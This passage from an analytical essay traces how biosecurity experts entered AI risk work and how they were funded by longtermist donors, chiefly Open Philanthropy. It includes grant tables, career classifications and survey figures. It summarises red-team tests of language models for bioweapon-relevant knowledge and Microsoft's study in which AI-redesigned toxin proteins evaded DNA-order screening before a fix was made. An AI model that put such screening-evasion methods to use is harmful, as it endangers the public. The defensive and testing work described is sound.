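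The founding of SecureBio in 2022 is a better marker of when Esvelt became an insider than his years of involvement, because from then on he was responsible for one of the network's own institutions. By that measure, he had been an insider for about a year when he turned to AI. Years of involvement don't show how closely someone worked with the network. The Oxford institute's research scholars stayed for only two years but worked beside AI risk researchers every day. Esvelt, after four years, was a professor with his own laboratory, and a grant alone would not have given him new colleagues.

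Donoughe became part of the network faster than Esvelt did. In February 2024 he had no known connection with it, and about two years later he was choosing between two of its institutions, SecureBio and RAND. He also worked full-time for SecureBio, while Esvelt kept his position at MIT throughout. Donoughe was a newcomer to the network in 2024, so his move to RAND in 2026 did not add a new person to it.

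## Biosecurity bodies and companies with other origins

SecureBio received longtermist money from its first year. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security opened in 1998 and the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2001, before any such money existed and before the Future of Humanity Institute opened. Each later received tens of millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy and now works on AI. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, and Microsoft also put biologists to work on AI risk, at first sight without help from longtermists.

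### Who pays the older organisations

The Johns Hopkins centre is a think tank that was most influential in the years around the 2001 anthrax letters. In 2005 it ran an exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state during a smallpox attack. According to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), the US government had lost some interest in biosecurity by 2017, but the centre still relied heavily on government grants and contracts. Open Philanthropy thought this reliance limited the centre's independence.

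Open Philanthropy's $16 million grant that January came to about $5.3 million a year for three years. The foundation expected the centre's annual budget to rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million, so one longtermist funder would supply about two-thirds of it. The increase was only about half the grant's annual value because some of the money replaced support from UPMC, the hospital group that had housed the centre, and some let staff drop projects they considered less important. The centre planned to spend about a third of its money and staff time on global catastrophic risks and the rest on ordinary health security.

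The foundation knew that the centre gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than the foundation did, and it planned to help choose the projects. It described the grant as a way to make the centre more independent. The grant did free the centre from government contracts, but a donor that supplies two-thirds of a budget and comments on the choice of projects can influence the work without making demands. These figures make Lentzos's worry about donor influence and Nancy Connell's account of pressure inside the centre easier to believe. However, the foundation agreed that most of the centre's work would not be about catastrophes.

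The former senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative to reduce the danger from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* attributes a $6 million grant in October 2017 partly to the foundation's confidence in Elizabeth Cameron, who had come from the White House that March to lead the biosecurity programme. Open Philanthropy again did not expect the grantee to focus on global catastrophes as much as it did itself. It also thought nobody else was likely to give the programme much general support, so it probably provided a large share of the programme's income, though no figure has been published.

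The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security received a second large grant in 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*), and the Nuclear Threat Initiative received a further, smaller grant in 2018 (Good Ventures, *Nuclear Threat Initiative*).

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Use | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins centre | January 2017 | $16,000,000 | General support and work on catastrophic risks | Open Philanthropy |
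| Johns Hopkins centre | September 2019 | $20,192,755 | Biosecurity and catastrophic risks | Open Philanthropy |
| Johns Hopkins centre | After February 2020 | $3,908,161 | Doctoral students | Open Philanthropy |
| Johns Hopkins centre | 2023 | $10,000,000 | Biosecurity and pandemic risks | Open Philanthropy |
| Johns Hopkins centre | 2024 and undated | $468,201 | Two grants for early-career professionals | Open Philanthropy |
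| Nuclear Threat Initiative | October 2017 | $6,000,000 | Biosecurity programme | Open Philanthropy |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | November 2018 | $1,904,942 | Catastrophic biological risks | Good Ventures |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | February 2020 | $8,000,000, or $7,000,045 in another record | Biosecurity programme | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | May 2020 | $500,000 | Covid-19 | Open Philanthropy |
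| Nuclear Threat Initiative | 2021 | $1,250,000 | Catastrophic biological risks | Open Philanthropy |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | 2023 | $7,831,500 | Catastrophic biological risks | Open Philanthropy |

The centre's grants total more than $50 million and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's about $25 million. Longterm Wiki puts the Initiative's total at more than $29 million, probably because it includes grants missing from the table, such as one from July 2018. Together the two organisations received more than a quarter of the roughly $260 million that the foundation's biosecurity programme has given away, and about ten times as much as the five rounds of scholarships. The foundation mostly paid existing organisations when it wanted experienced biosecurity specialists.

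### Jaime Yassif and Tom Inglesby

Jaime Yassif handled both of the first large grants at Open Philanthropy. She had a doctorate in biophysics and a master's degree from the war studies department at King's College London. She had advised the US Defense Department on a programme to reduce weapons threats and had previously worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD* credits her with about $40 million of grants at Open Philanthropy. She was in the job by January 2017 and was still investigating grants in June 2018, the date Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* gives for a $127,600 grant for a fellowship and panel at a synthetic biology conference.

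In November 2018 the foundation gave the Nuclear Threat Initiative $1.9 million. NTI announced the grant together with Yassif's appointment as a senior fellow to run the projects it funded. She arrived in 2019 and later became vice president, according to NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*. It is unclear who at the foundation approved the grant. A programme officer leaving to run grant-funded projects at a grantee is a good example of how closely funders and grantees can be connected, but Yassif was also returning to a former employer in the field where she had trained. She is a recruited specialist, since her government career came before her longtermist post.

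Under Yassif, who stepped down at the end of 2025, the programme began working on AI. It published forecasts of what AI could do in biology and campaigned for "managed access", which means giving risky tools and data only to people with a verified identity and purpose. It also launched a separate organisation in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which works on screening DNA orders. NTI named Jake Jordan, who had worked there from 2018 to 2020, as Yassif's successor.

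Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was publishing on biological threats well before effective altruism existed. Open Philanthropy's account of the 2017 grant cites papers of his from 1999 and 2015. By November 2023 he was testifying on AI in health care. The centre lists several responses it made over the next few months to government requests for advice about AI, including one about models that anyone can download. Government agencies did as much as any donor to draw the centre into AI work.

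Open Philanthropy funds Inglesby's centre, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and their views on AI are close. In June 2024 the centre's researchers released a paper urging people who test AI models to prioritise the capabilities with the worst possible consequences. Open Philanthropy ranks biological risks in the same way. However, the centre had been running exercises that simulated smallpox attacks long before it received Open Philanthropy's money, and it might well have reached the same view on its own.

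### A fellowship for both kinds of specialist

The centre also runs the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, a fellowship for people early in their careers. Stanford University (2022) reported that 30 people joined that year, including Jassi Pannu, a doctor at its medical school. According to Open Philanthropy, Snyder-Beattie, formerly of the Oxford institute, is also an alumnus. Sandbrink and Gopal probably are too.

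Through the fellowship, a doctor could meet someone from a longtermist institute before either worked on AI, although not all graduates met, since they attended in different years. The fellowship also taught longtermists to work with public health officials and arms control experts, who had little reason to visit Littlegate House. These ties could become circular. Snyder-Beattie, for example, was also the investigator for the foundation's $20 million grant to the centre in 2019.

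### Jassi Pannu and controls on training data

Pannu trained in medicine at Stanford, treated patients there during the Covid-19 pandemic and worked as a doctor in Uganda. Before she worked on AI risk, she developed AI diagnostic tools at Google. Her permanent post at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security dates from 2025, according to the centre's *Jassi Pannu, MD*. She counts as a funded partner because of her employer.

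But her ties to longtermists are older than that post. In June 2022, Stanford reported that she was mentoring students for its Existential Risks Initiative. That October, she was a guest on the podcast Hear This Idea (2022), whose host wanted listeners to hear about the larger biosecurity coalition that exists mostly outside effective altruism. Both descriptions were fair, since she was a hospital doctor who mentored students in the evenings and so had ties to the institution without really joining it.

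In December 2025 Pannu told a committee of the US House of Representatives that biological AI models, which learn from data such as gene sequences, had been neglected compared with chatbots. She said developers often released new ones without basic safety checks (Pannu 2025, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). She asked Congress to pass a law on gene synthesis and to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, authority to decide which of these models were dangerous. Nelson and her colleagues in London had advised against regulating such tools for now, so on this point the funded partner wanted more government action than the people from Oxford.

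Two months later Pannu and eight others published a plan to restrict the data, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, named after laboratory safety levels.

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open to all |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access with a log of use |
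| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Approved projects only |
| 4 | Changes that make a possible pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Users who pass screening in advance, under the strictest monitoring |

At the top two levels, scientists would send their code to a secure computer and take away only results that had passed a check. Health researchers in England already use patient records this way. *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Pannu, puts the share of data that would be restricted at about 1%.

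The evidence for the plan comes from experiments with two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2. Their developers left data on certain viruses out of training, and the models then did worse on tests involving those viruses. Some of the researchers who proposed the plan later trained Evo 2 on the kind of data that had been left out, and its performance improved. Both results suggest that training data affect what these models can do. Bloomfield and colleagues do not want to leave the choice of what to exclude to each developer because, as the second result shows, someone else can add the data back if they stay public.

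Bloomfield and colleagues' plan covers only new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already online. It also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that laboratory measurements of what a virus does will give a model more dangerous capabilities than its genetic sequence alone. They acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone, and that the levels will need revision if such models generalise well enough.

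For enforcement, they want Congress to create an independent board with clear rules, deadlines for its decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with federal grants, and would lapse for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. Doni Bloomfield is a law professor, and this part of the plan draws very little on longtermism and mainly on decades of complaints about slow and arbitrary research committees.

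The funding is more mixed. Five of the nine authors declare money from Open Philanthropy, two of them through RAND, and a sixth had a scholarship from Horizon. They state that no funder played a part in the research. A companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), adds Inglesby and several university scientists as authors. More than 100 researchers at a 2025 conference had endorsed controls of this kind, as had a national commission on biotechnology, so it is hard to dismiss the idea as one donor's project.

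Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that the worry was not the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Sandbrink had made the same distinction between chatbots and biological tools three years earlier. Like the Oxford group, Pannu sees terrorists and lone individuals as the main concern. She argued in the *Bioinfohazards* interview that a pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a state because the state could not easily protect its own people. Lentzos, however, thinks states are the greater danger.

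Pannu's work on AI risk has since extended beyond institutions that longtermists fund. She became director of frontier safety at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a nonprofit that focuses on AI for biology, according to Stanford FSI's *Biosecurity in an Age of AI*. The Center for Global Development lists her on the scientific panel that advises the European Union's AI Office.

### Rocco Casagrande and Gryphon Scientific

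Casagrande, the former weapons inspector who took test tubes to the White House, is a funded partner under the definitions used for everyone else, although his background makes him look like an outsider. Open Philanthropy's *Gryphon Scientific* records a three-year grant of $2 million to his firm in May 2020, again with Snyder-Beattie as investigator. The grant was therefore probably still running when Gryphon began to test language models in February 2023.

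The grant does not make Casagrande a longtermist recruit, because it paid for experiments on biosafety, the prevention of laboratory accidents, which is one of the subjects Lentzos feared that catastrophic risks would crowd out. Gryphon's AI work came from a customer, Anthropic. Casagrande (2023) says in a statement for a Senate forum, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, that Anthropic approached the firm and asked it to probe Anthropic's models. That request came five months before the White House commitments on outside testing that Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes. Anthropic had its own links to the longtermist network, including an investment from Moskovitz, but it went to Gryphon for virologists and people with decades of experience in biosecurity.

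Casagrande's staff wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge an attacker would need. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so they asked each question at least ten times. The models made many mistakes but got almost every question right at least once. With the developers' help, the team then asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions that imitated models from months or a year before, and these did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that he had tested the models at an unusual time. A year earlier he would probably have called the risk low, and a year later models that could truly help an attacker might already be available.

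Gryphon also worked with RAND on what seems to be the planning experiment that RAND published in January 2024. Casagrande, who came from the older biosecurity profession, gave a more worrying account of the experiment than RAND did. A month before RAND published, he told the senators that teams with a language model had done significantly better on the operational side of their plans and no better on the science. He called the finding preliminary because there were few teams. RAND reported no significant difference overall.

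A study with OpenAI followed in 2024. *Biorisk gym*, a proposal for new kinds of model tests, describes how people with different amounts of biological training tried tasks with and without AI. It reports the conclusion that GPT-4 posed minimal risk. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, and its later assessments were much less reassuring.

Casagrande agreed with the people from longtermist institutions on most questions. Like Sandbrink, he wanted larger controlled experiments, and like Esvelt's group, he expected the next models to be more dangerous than current ones. He differed on what counted as harm. Gryphon gathered more than 20 biosecurity experts for Anthropic, and they listed kinds of misuse that would never threaten humanity's future, such as damage to an ecosystem or to the quality of life of an ethnic minority. Someone who ranks risks by their effect on future generations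 would put most of these near the bottom. Casagrande said he hoped the exercise would keep people in AI safety from taking too narrow a view.

Anthropic has since reported that in 2026 it banned accounts after researchers had used Claude for advanced biology that could also help a weapons programme, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. These users were apparently not beginners, and Casagrande had warned in 2023 that models might help experienced scientists with the parts of a project outside their training.

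### Microsoft's test of gene-synthesis screening

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, has a better claim to independence. He has a medical degree and a doctorate, and is not known to have held a post at a longtermist institution or received a grant from one before this work. He began it on his own initiative in 2023, when he was organising a workshop on AI and biosecurity and wanted a concrete example for the guests, as he told the Microsoft Research podcast. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a colleague who had come to AI from synthetic biology, whether free AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that companies would fail to recognise it.

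The companies make DNA to order. Their software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, but AI can design a protein with a similar shape and a very different sequence. Horvitz and Wittmann generated thousands of altered versions of a well-known toxin, only as computer files, and asked companies to screen them. Almost all got through. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies made one of the screening programs, told The Tech (*Preventing the next bioweapon*, 2025) that he was alarmed when he saw the results.

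A White House biosecurity official advised Horvitz not to circulate the paper. He and Wittmann instead worked privately with the screening companies on a fix, as software firms do when they repair a security flaw before announcing it. They widened the test to 72 proteins, and the companies updated their software. GlobalSpec, a trade publication, reports that the new versions caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The companies received the fix in mid-2024, and *Science* published the study in October 2025. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been toxic.

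*Science* rejected the first version that Horvitz's team submitted because it left out too much detail. The team had consulted widely about information hazards and received contradictory advice. They published most of the study and sorted the rest into tiers, and IBBIS decides who may see each one. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and lets them reply. This arrangement was a practical response to the kind of secrecy that Nadia had complained about. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that developers of biological AI found the study more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data.

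Alexanian is also the study's main link to the longtermist network. She had written a guide to information hazards with a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, and IBBIS came out of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's programme. Its Founders Pledge page, *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science*, describes it as a way to reduce global catastrophic risks and other risks. By contrast, James Diggans, another co-author, spent five years among US biodefence specialists at the research organisation MITRE and then ten running biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, a DNA company. *The Paraphrase Project* lists twelve authors for the *Science* paper, and Microsoft and the screening industry supplied most of the expertise.

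Horvitz's group and longtermists separately concluded that DNA synthesis needs safeguards. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) supports a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar to require screening of DNA orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative endorsed the same bill, and Sandbrink and Matheny had both called for safeguards on DNA synthesis years before. The Microsoft study gave all of them a test they had lacked, on the software that companies actually used.

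They disagree more about where else to intervene. Wittmann argued that safeguards should focus less on individual AI models and more on the whole system of making biological products, because a model that can design a useful protein can also design a harmful one. An AI company naturally prefers rules that fall on DNA manufacturers, so Microsoft's position deserves some caution. Diggans, who works for one of those manufacturers, was glad to hear Wittmann say that the synthesis industry should not be the only line of defence. Beal was most worried that people would overreact and try to shut everything down.

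By 2025 the Microsoft team had begun working with people whom longtermists had funded. That year Horvitz, Diggans and Alexanian co-wrote a report on AI and biotechnology with Yassif and Esvelt.

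## How the cases compare, and how many people moved in which direction

Esvelt, Yassif, Horvitz and Diggans wrote a report together after coming to the subject by different routes. The table compares their careers with the others. A question mark means the placement is uncertain, and "by 2021" means 2021 or earlier.

| Person | Group | First longtermist post or grant | First AI work | Years between |
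|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassidy Nelson | Existing member? | By 2021 | By February 2024 | About 3 |
| Jonas Sandbrink | Existing member | Before 2023 | 2023 | Unknown |
| Anjali Gopal | Existing member? | By October 2023 | By October 2023 | Unknown |
| Piers Millett | Recruited specialist | 2016 | By July 2025 | Up to 9 |
| Jason Matheny | Recruited specialist? | Between 2005 and 2009 | Between 2009 and 2016 | Up to 11 |
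| Jaime Yassif | Recruited specialist | By January 2017 | By 2024 | About 7 |
| Kevin Esvelt | Recruited specialist? | March 2019 | 2023 | 4 |
| Seth Donoughe | Recruited specialist | 2024 | 2024 | 0 |
| Tom Inglesby | Funded partner | 2016 | By November 2023 | About 7 |
| Elizabeth Cameron | Funded partner | October 2017 | By July 2025 | Up to 8 |
| Rocco Casagrande | Funded partner | May 2020 | February 2023 | Nearly 3 |
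| Jassi Pannu | Funded partner? | By June 2022 | By 2025 | About 3 |
| Eric Horvitz | Independent specialist | None found | Before 2023 | – |
| James Diggans | Independent specialist | None found | By July 2025 | – |
| Richard Moulange | Joint entrant | 2023 | 2023 | 0 |
| Sanyu Rajakumar | Joint entrant? | Undated | Undated | Unknown |
| Oliver Crook | Joint entrant? | Undated | Undated | Unknown |
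| Jasper Götting | Unplaced | Spring 2024 or earlier | By 2025 | Unknown |
| Gregory Lewis | No AI post found | By 2019 | – | – |
| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | No AI post found | By 2017 | – | – |

Among people whose dates are known, only Matheny and Horvitz took up AI before 2023. The length of the gap therefore depends almost entirely on when a person first took a longtermist post or grant. Yassif's gap of seven years is longer than Casagrande's because she had been in the network longer when chatbots that could discuss virology became available to everyone, and it doesn't mean that she ignored AI during that time.

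Only three of the twenty people here are existing members, the group that best fits the description of insiders changing subject, and two of those three are doubtful cases. Recruited specialists and funded partners are more common. But these twenty people have unusually good public records, so the proportions among them are very weak evidence about the field.

The group placements could also easily change. Esvelt fits two definitions, and would count as an existing member if an established career did not take precedence. Matheny would also be an existing member if his years as a student did not count as a career. Moving both would make existing members the largest group, with five people. Nelson would leave that group if a few years of public health practice in Australia counted as an established career.

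Gopal counts as an existing member only if she did her wastewater research at SecureBio or in Esvelt's MIT group. If she did it elsewhere, her first longtermist post may have been the AI project, and she would look more like a recruited specialist. Pannu's classification depends on whether evening mentoring for Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative counts as a post. Classifying Rajakumar and Crook requires the dates of their first jobs.

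Götting held his fellowship at Convergent Research. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists a $400,000 grant to Convergent Research for biosecurity projects. If the grant paid for his fellowship, he had longtermist backing before he tested any AI model and would count as an existing member.

### Forty signatories

A list that someone else drew up is a better test than a set of chosen cases. In July 2025 the AIxBio Global Forum, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative runs, published such a list, the signatories to its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* (2025). They warned that AI could lower the barriers to a biological attack and increase the harm an attacker could do. Sandbrink, who signed the statement, had made the same two-part argument in 2023. The signatories thought that it could become feasible within a few years to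 design pathogens more dangerous than natural ones unless developers built sufficient guardrails.

The July version of NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* has 40 signatories, and the list on the web page has since grown to 43. The count below uses the 40 because the date of that list is known. It treats a signatory as linked to longtermist institutions only where there is evidence of a relevant post or grant, or of substantial longtermist money going to the person's employer. Diggans counts as independent because his career before AI is known and shows none of these links.

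| Group | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Existing member | 3 | Gopal, Nelson, Sandbrink |
| Recruited specialist | 3 | Esvelt, Millett, Yassif |
| Funded partner | 4 | Cameron, Inglesby and two others |
| Independent specialist | 1 | Diggans |
| Joint entrant | 0 | |
| Unknown | 29 | |

Cameron signed with Brown University's Pandemic Center as her affiliation. The center received $450,000 in March 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"*. She has therefore worked for two organisations that took the foundation's money. One of the two unnamed funded partners works at the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the other at Blueprint Biosecurity, which received $950,000 from Open Philanthropy in two general grants. If longtermists founded Blueprint or provide most of its money, the partner who works there belongs in one of the first two groups.

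How many of the 40 are insiders depends on the definition, and even more on the unknown group.

| Who counts as an insider | Known insiders | Share of all 40 | Share of the 11 placed | Share if every unknown is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing members only | 3 | 8% | 27% | 80% |
| Existing members and recruited specialists | 6 | 15% | 55% | 88% |
| The same, with funded partners | 10 | 25% | 91% | 98% |

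Adding funded partners raises the number of known insiders from six to ten, or 91% of the people whose careers could be traced. That percentage is almost worthless as an estimate for all the signatories. Careers are easiest to trace when a person's name or employer appears in a longtermist funder's grant records, so the traceable people were always likely to be insiders. We can safely conclude only that at least a quarter of the signatories had some longtermist tie, on the widest definition.

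"Unknown" means only that the person's career before AI has not been traced. Many of the 29 are prominent, and a longer search would be enough to classify most of them. Four were at AI organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, when they signed, and probably moved from AI into biosecurity. Another eight were at institutions in China, India, Nigeria, Singapore or South Korea. They may well be independent specialists, although Open Philanthropy also funds research far from Washington and Oxford, including the ultraviolet light study in South Africa.

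Even a complete count would describe only this list, not the field. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* names 19 members, 13 of whom signed, so about a third of the signatures came from people already in the organisers' forum. Two signatories work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. These ties probably added funded partners to the list. The organisers also wanted members from many countries, which probably added independent specialists. The list does not show which effect is larger.

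People also chose whether to sign. NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* invited readers to add their names, and a biologist who thinks AI adds little danger had no reason to do so. Signing is also a much smaller commitment than changing jobs. The signatories include Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and it would be odd to count her as a biosecurity researcher who moved into AI.

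### What the surveys measured

Surveys of effective altruists reach far more people, but most of their questions are about opinions. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the 2024 survey for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. About 1,850 people answered it. Around 70% rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and 62% said the same of biosecurity. The gap was much larger for the highest rating, which 35% gave to AI risk and 15% to biosecurity. Biosecurity had also slipped since the previous survey, while AI risk had risen.

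Highly engaged members rated AI risk higher than less engaged members did, but the two groups rated biosecurity about the same. The difference on AI could mean that people drift towards AI as they get more involved, or it could equally mean that people who dislike the emphasis on AI lose interest and stop answering surveys.

The published summaries give no correlation between ratings of AI risk and ratings of biosecurity. The closest figure comes from Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey*, who analysed about 3,000 responses from 2022. They compared each respondent's ratings of two causes, scoring 1 if the first was higher, 0 if it was lower and 0.5 for a tie. The average for AI risk against biosecurity was near 0.5, so neither cause was reliably ahead. This average doesn't show whether the ratings were correlated, because it would be 0.5 if everybody rated the two causes equally, and also if half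 the respondents cared only about AI and the other half only about biosecurity.

Analysis of earlier survey rounds found that ratings of AI, biosecurity and other existential risks tended to rise and fall together. But Elsey and Moss also found that agreement with longtermist ideas was linked much more strongly to rating AI risk highly than to rating biosecurity highly. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, when people had to choose a single broad cause, 85% of those who had put AI risk at the top chose the long-term future, compared with 55% of those who had put biosecurity there. An effective altruist who works on biosecurity may well do so because pandemics kill people now.

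The 2019 survey is also the best source on changes of mind. Of the 1,944 people who answered the question, 42% had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Among those who changed, 57% had left global poverty and 11% had left climate change, while a little over half now favoured the long-term future. These figures don't show how many people moved from biosecurity to AI, because the broad version of the question counted both as part of the long-term future, and a person who switched between them would not appear to have moved. In the detailed version, the analysts combined many of the smaller causes because few people had started in them.

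People can also change how they rank causes without changing jobs. The most useful figures on what people actually work on are in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which gives estimates for 2019.

| | AI risk | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most engaged members' work | 18% | 4% |
| Estimated people | 430 | 96 |
| Annual funding | $40 million | $41 million |

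80,000 Hours calls these figures extremely rough, and a later correction leaves it unclear how engaged the people counted were. The proportions are still informative. Biosecurity had as much money as AI risk but less than a quarter of the people, so losing a number of researchers that AI risk would barely notice could seriously harm it. If all 96 had moved to AI, the AI group would have grown by 22% and biosecurity would have had no one left. The same number moving the other way would have doubled the biosecurity group.

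### Traffic in both directions

There seems to be no complete count of the people who moved in either direction. The available information consists of a handful of individual careers, some impressions from well-placed people, and a lot of contradictory advice.

Carrick Flynn moved from AI to pandemic prevention. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Carrick Flynn* (2022) describes a Yale-trained lawyer who was a research affiliate in AI strategy, policy and governance, then a fellow at the Georgetown centre that Matheny had founded. In 2022 he ran for the US House of Representatives in Oregon, and Snyder-Beattie endorsed him in a personal capacity. Snyder-Beattie's post, *The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)* (signed ASB, 2022), called Flynn the first person ever to run for Congress on a platform of preventing pandemics. The $5,800 in the title was the most that one donor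 could give.

OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district* (2022) reported that a committee linked to Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funded effective altruist causes, had spent more than $7 million on Flynn's behalf. No other congressional candidate in the country had attracted half as much outside money at that point. Flynn lost the Democratic primary on 17 May, according to Ballotpedia's *Carrick Flynn*. The EA Forum's *Carrick Flynn* reports that he won 13,052 votes to Andrea Salinas's 26,101, and credits him with work on both pandemic preparedness and AI. Because he had worked on both subjects, the campaign changed his emphasis more than his field.

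Two years later, most of the shift seemed to be towards AI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, held more than 25 private conversations at two events around the end of February 2024, mostly with senior managers and researchers. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024), he reported a big increase in people working on AI safety, which he attributed partly to newcomers and partly to existing organisations reallocating their effort. His example was Rethink Priorities, which had started an AI policy think tank. This shows people joining AI work from within effective altruism, but it doesn't show that any of them came from biosecurity.

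In a comment on 9 May, Todd guessed that at least 60% of effective altruist resources for catastrophic risks now went to AI or to problems that follow from it, and added that "even the biorisk people are pretty focused on the AI/Bio intersection". This is the closest thing to direct testimony that biosecurity people changed subject as a group, but it is one man's impression, from conversations with people he could not name. He admitted to a special interest in AI and said he would like to hear from more people in biosecurity. Snyder-Beattie's masks and air-cleaning projects show that many biosecurity people were still working on other things.

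Careers advice also pushed people towards AI. According to *A pseudo mathematical formulation of direct work choice*, *Longtermists Should Work on AI* argued that even most longtermists with a biology background should switch. The most popular reply accepted that AI was the larger risk but objected that many individuals could do far more about a smaller one. 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known careers adviser, announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* in April 2025 that it would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. It kept its old pages online and suggested that someone else might start an organisation to advise on biosecurity careers that did not involve AI.

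Six months later, on 2 October 2025, Snyder-Beattie's colleague Ajeya Cotra gave the opposite advice. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Cotra (2025) wrote that a number of generalists in AI safety and policy (people good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done) should probably leave for biosecurity. She put existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, but thought biology was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work, such as stockpiling protective equipment. She thought physicists and mechanical engineers should find the move especially appealing, and that a background in biology was less necessary than people assumed.

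By Cotra's figures, the risk from AI is 7 to 30 times as large as the risk from biology, so her advice, like Snyder-Beattie's reason for staying in biosecurity, depends on how neglected biosecurity is. If the value of one more person falls in proportion to the number already working on a problem, AI would need at least seven times as many people as biosecurity before a typical generalist should switch to biosecurity. In 2019 it had about four and a half times as many. The ratio has probably risen since, given the growth Todd described, but no one has published a comparable estimate.

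Cotra said that biosecurity was not her field and that she was largely relying on Snyder-Beattie for the biological figure, so her 1–3% does not independently confirm his. When a commenter asked what her figure covered, she guessed that it included people using AI to make worse pathogens but left out an AI system using a pathogen to seize power. Masks would help in that second case too, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to biosecurity. Another commenter doubted that there was much evidence for existential risk from biology. Snyder-Beattie gave the example of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Natural defences might not work against them.

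Cotra had suggested that interested readers apply to work with Snyder-Beattie and help his team start and expand biosecurity organisations. Hazell seconded the advice in *JulianHazell's Quick takes*, although he too said he had not thought about it a great deal. People who followed it would change fields but stay within the funder's circle, much as some biologists had done when they moved from biology to AI. The number who took the advice is unknown.

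## What the cases mean for claims that the field has become more diverse

No AI risk organisation seems to have publicly cited its biosecurity recruits as proof that the field has become more diverse. Some have made weaker claims about breadth. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the signatories as a "historic coalition" of AI experts and nine other groups, including "pandemic scientists".

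As a list of professions this is accurate, but signatures can't show that nine professions each looked into AI and separately reached the same conclusion, which a reader could easily take the list to mean. The organisers confirmed who the signatories were but did not establish how they had come to agree. People who disagreed could not appear on the list, although the organisers did mention that Meta's leaders had not signed.

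The Federation of American Scientists made a more modest claim in a report on AI and biology, describing its global risk team as "policy experts, scientists, and researchers" who study dangers from nuclear war to asteroids (FAS, 2026). Both organisations described people's expertise without saying where they had worked before.

### Five kinds of diversity

A field can be diverse in its disciplines, demographic groups, funders, institutional backgrounds or worldviews, and a recruit may add to one kind of diversity without adding to the others.

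Biosecurity researchers diversified the field most clearly by discipline. Few computer scientists could have worked out which parts of laboratory skill a chatbot might supply, as Sandbrink did, or written hundreds of questions about practical virology. But the field did not become more diverse in every way. Roytburg and Miller describe two largely parallel tracks of research on making AI harmless in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Safety researchers study deceptive systems and existential risk, while ethics researchers study present harms such as social bias. A virologist who tests models for pandemic risk joins the safety track without bringing it closer to the ethics track.

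Some critics want a bigger change than biologists can supply. The Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?* summarises a 2023 article in *Science*. Published as Britain was putting £100 million into an AI taskforce, the article argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. Biologists can improve the tests of whether a chatbot can troubleshoot an experiment, but those tests are still part of a technical agenda.

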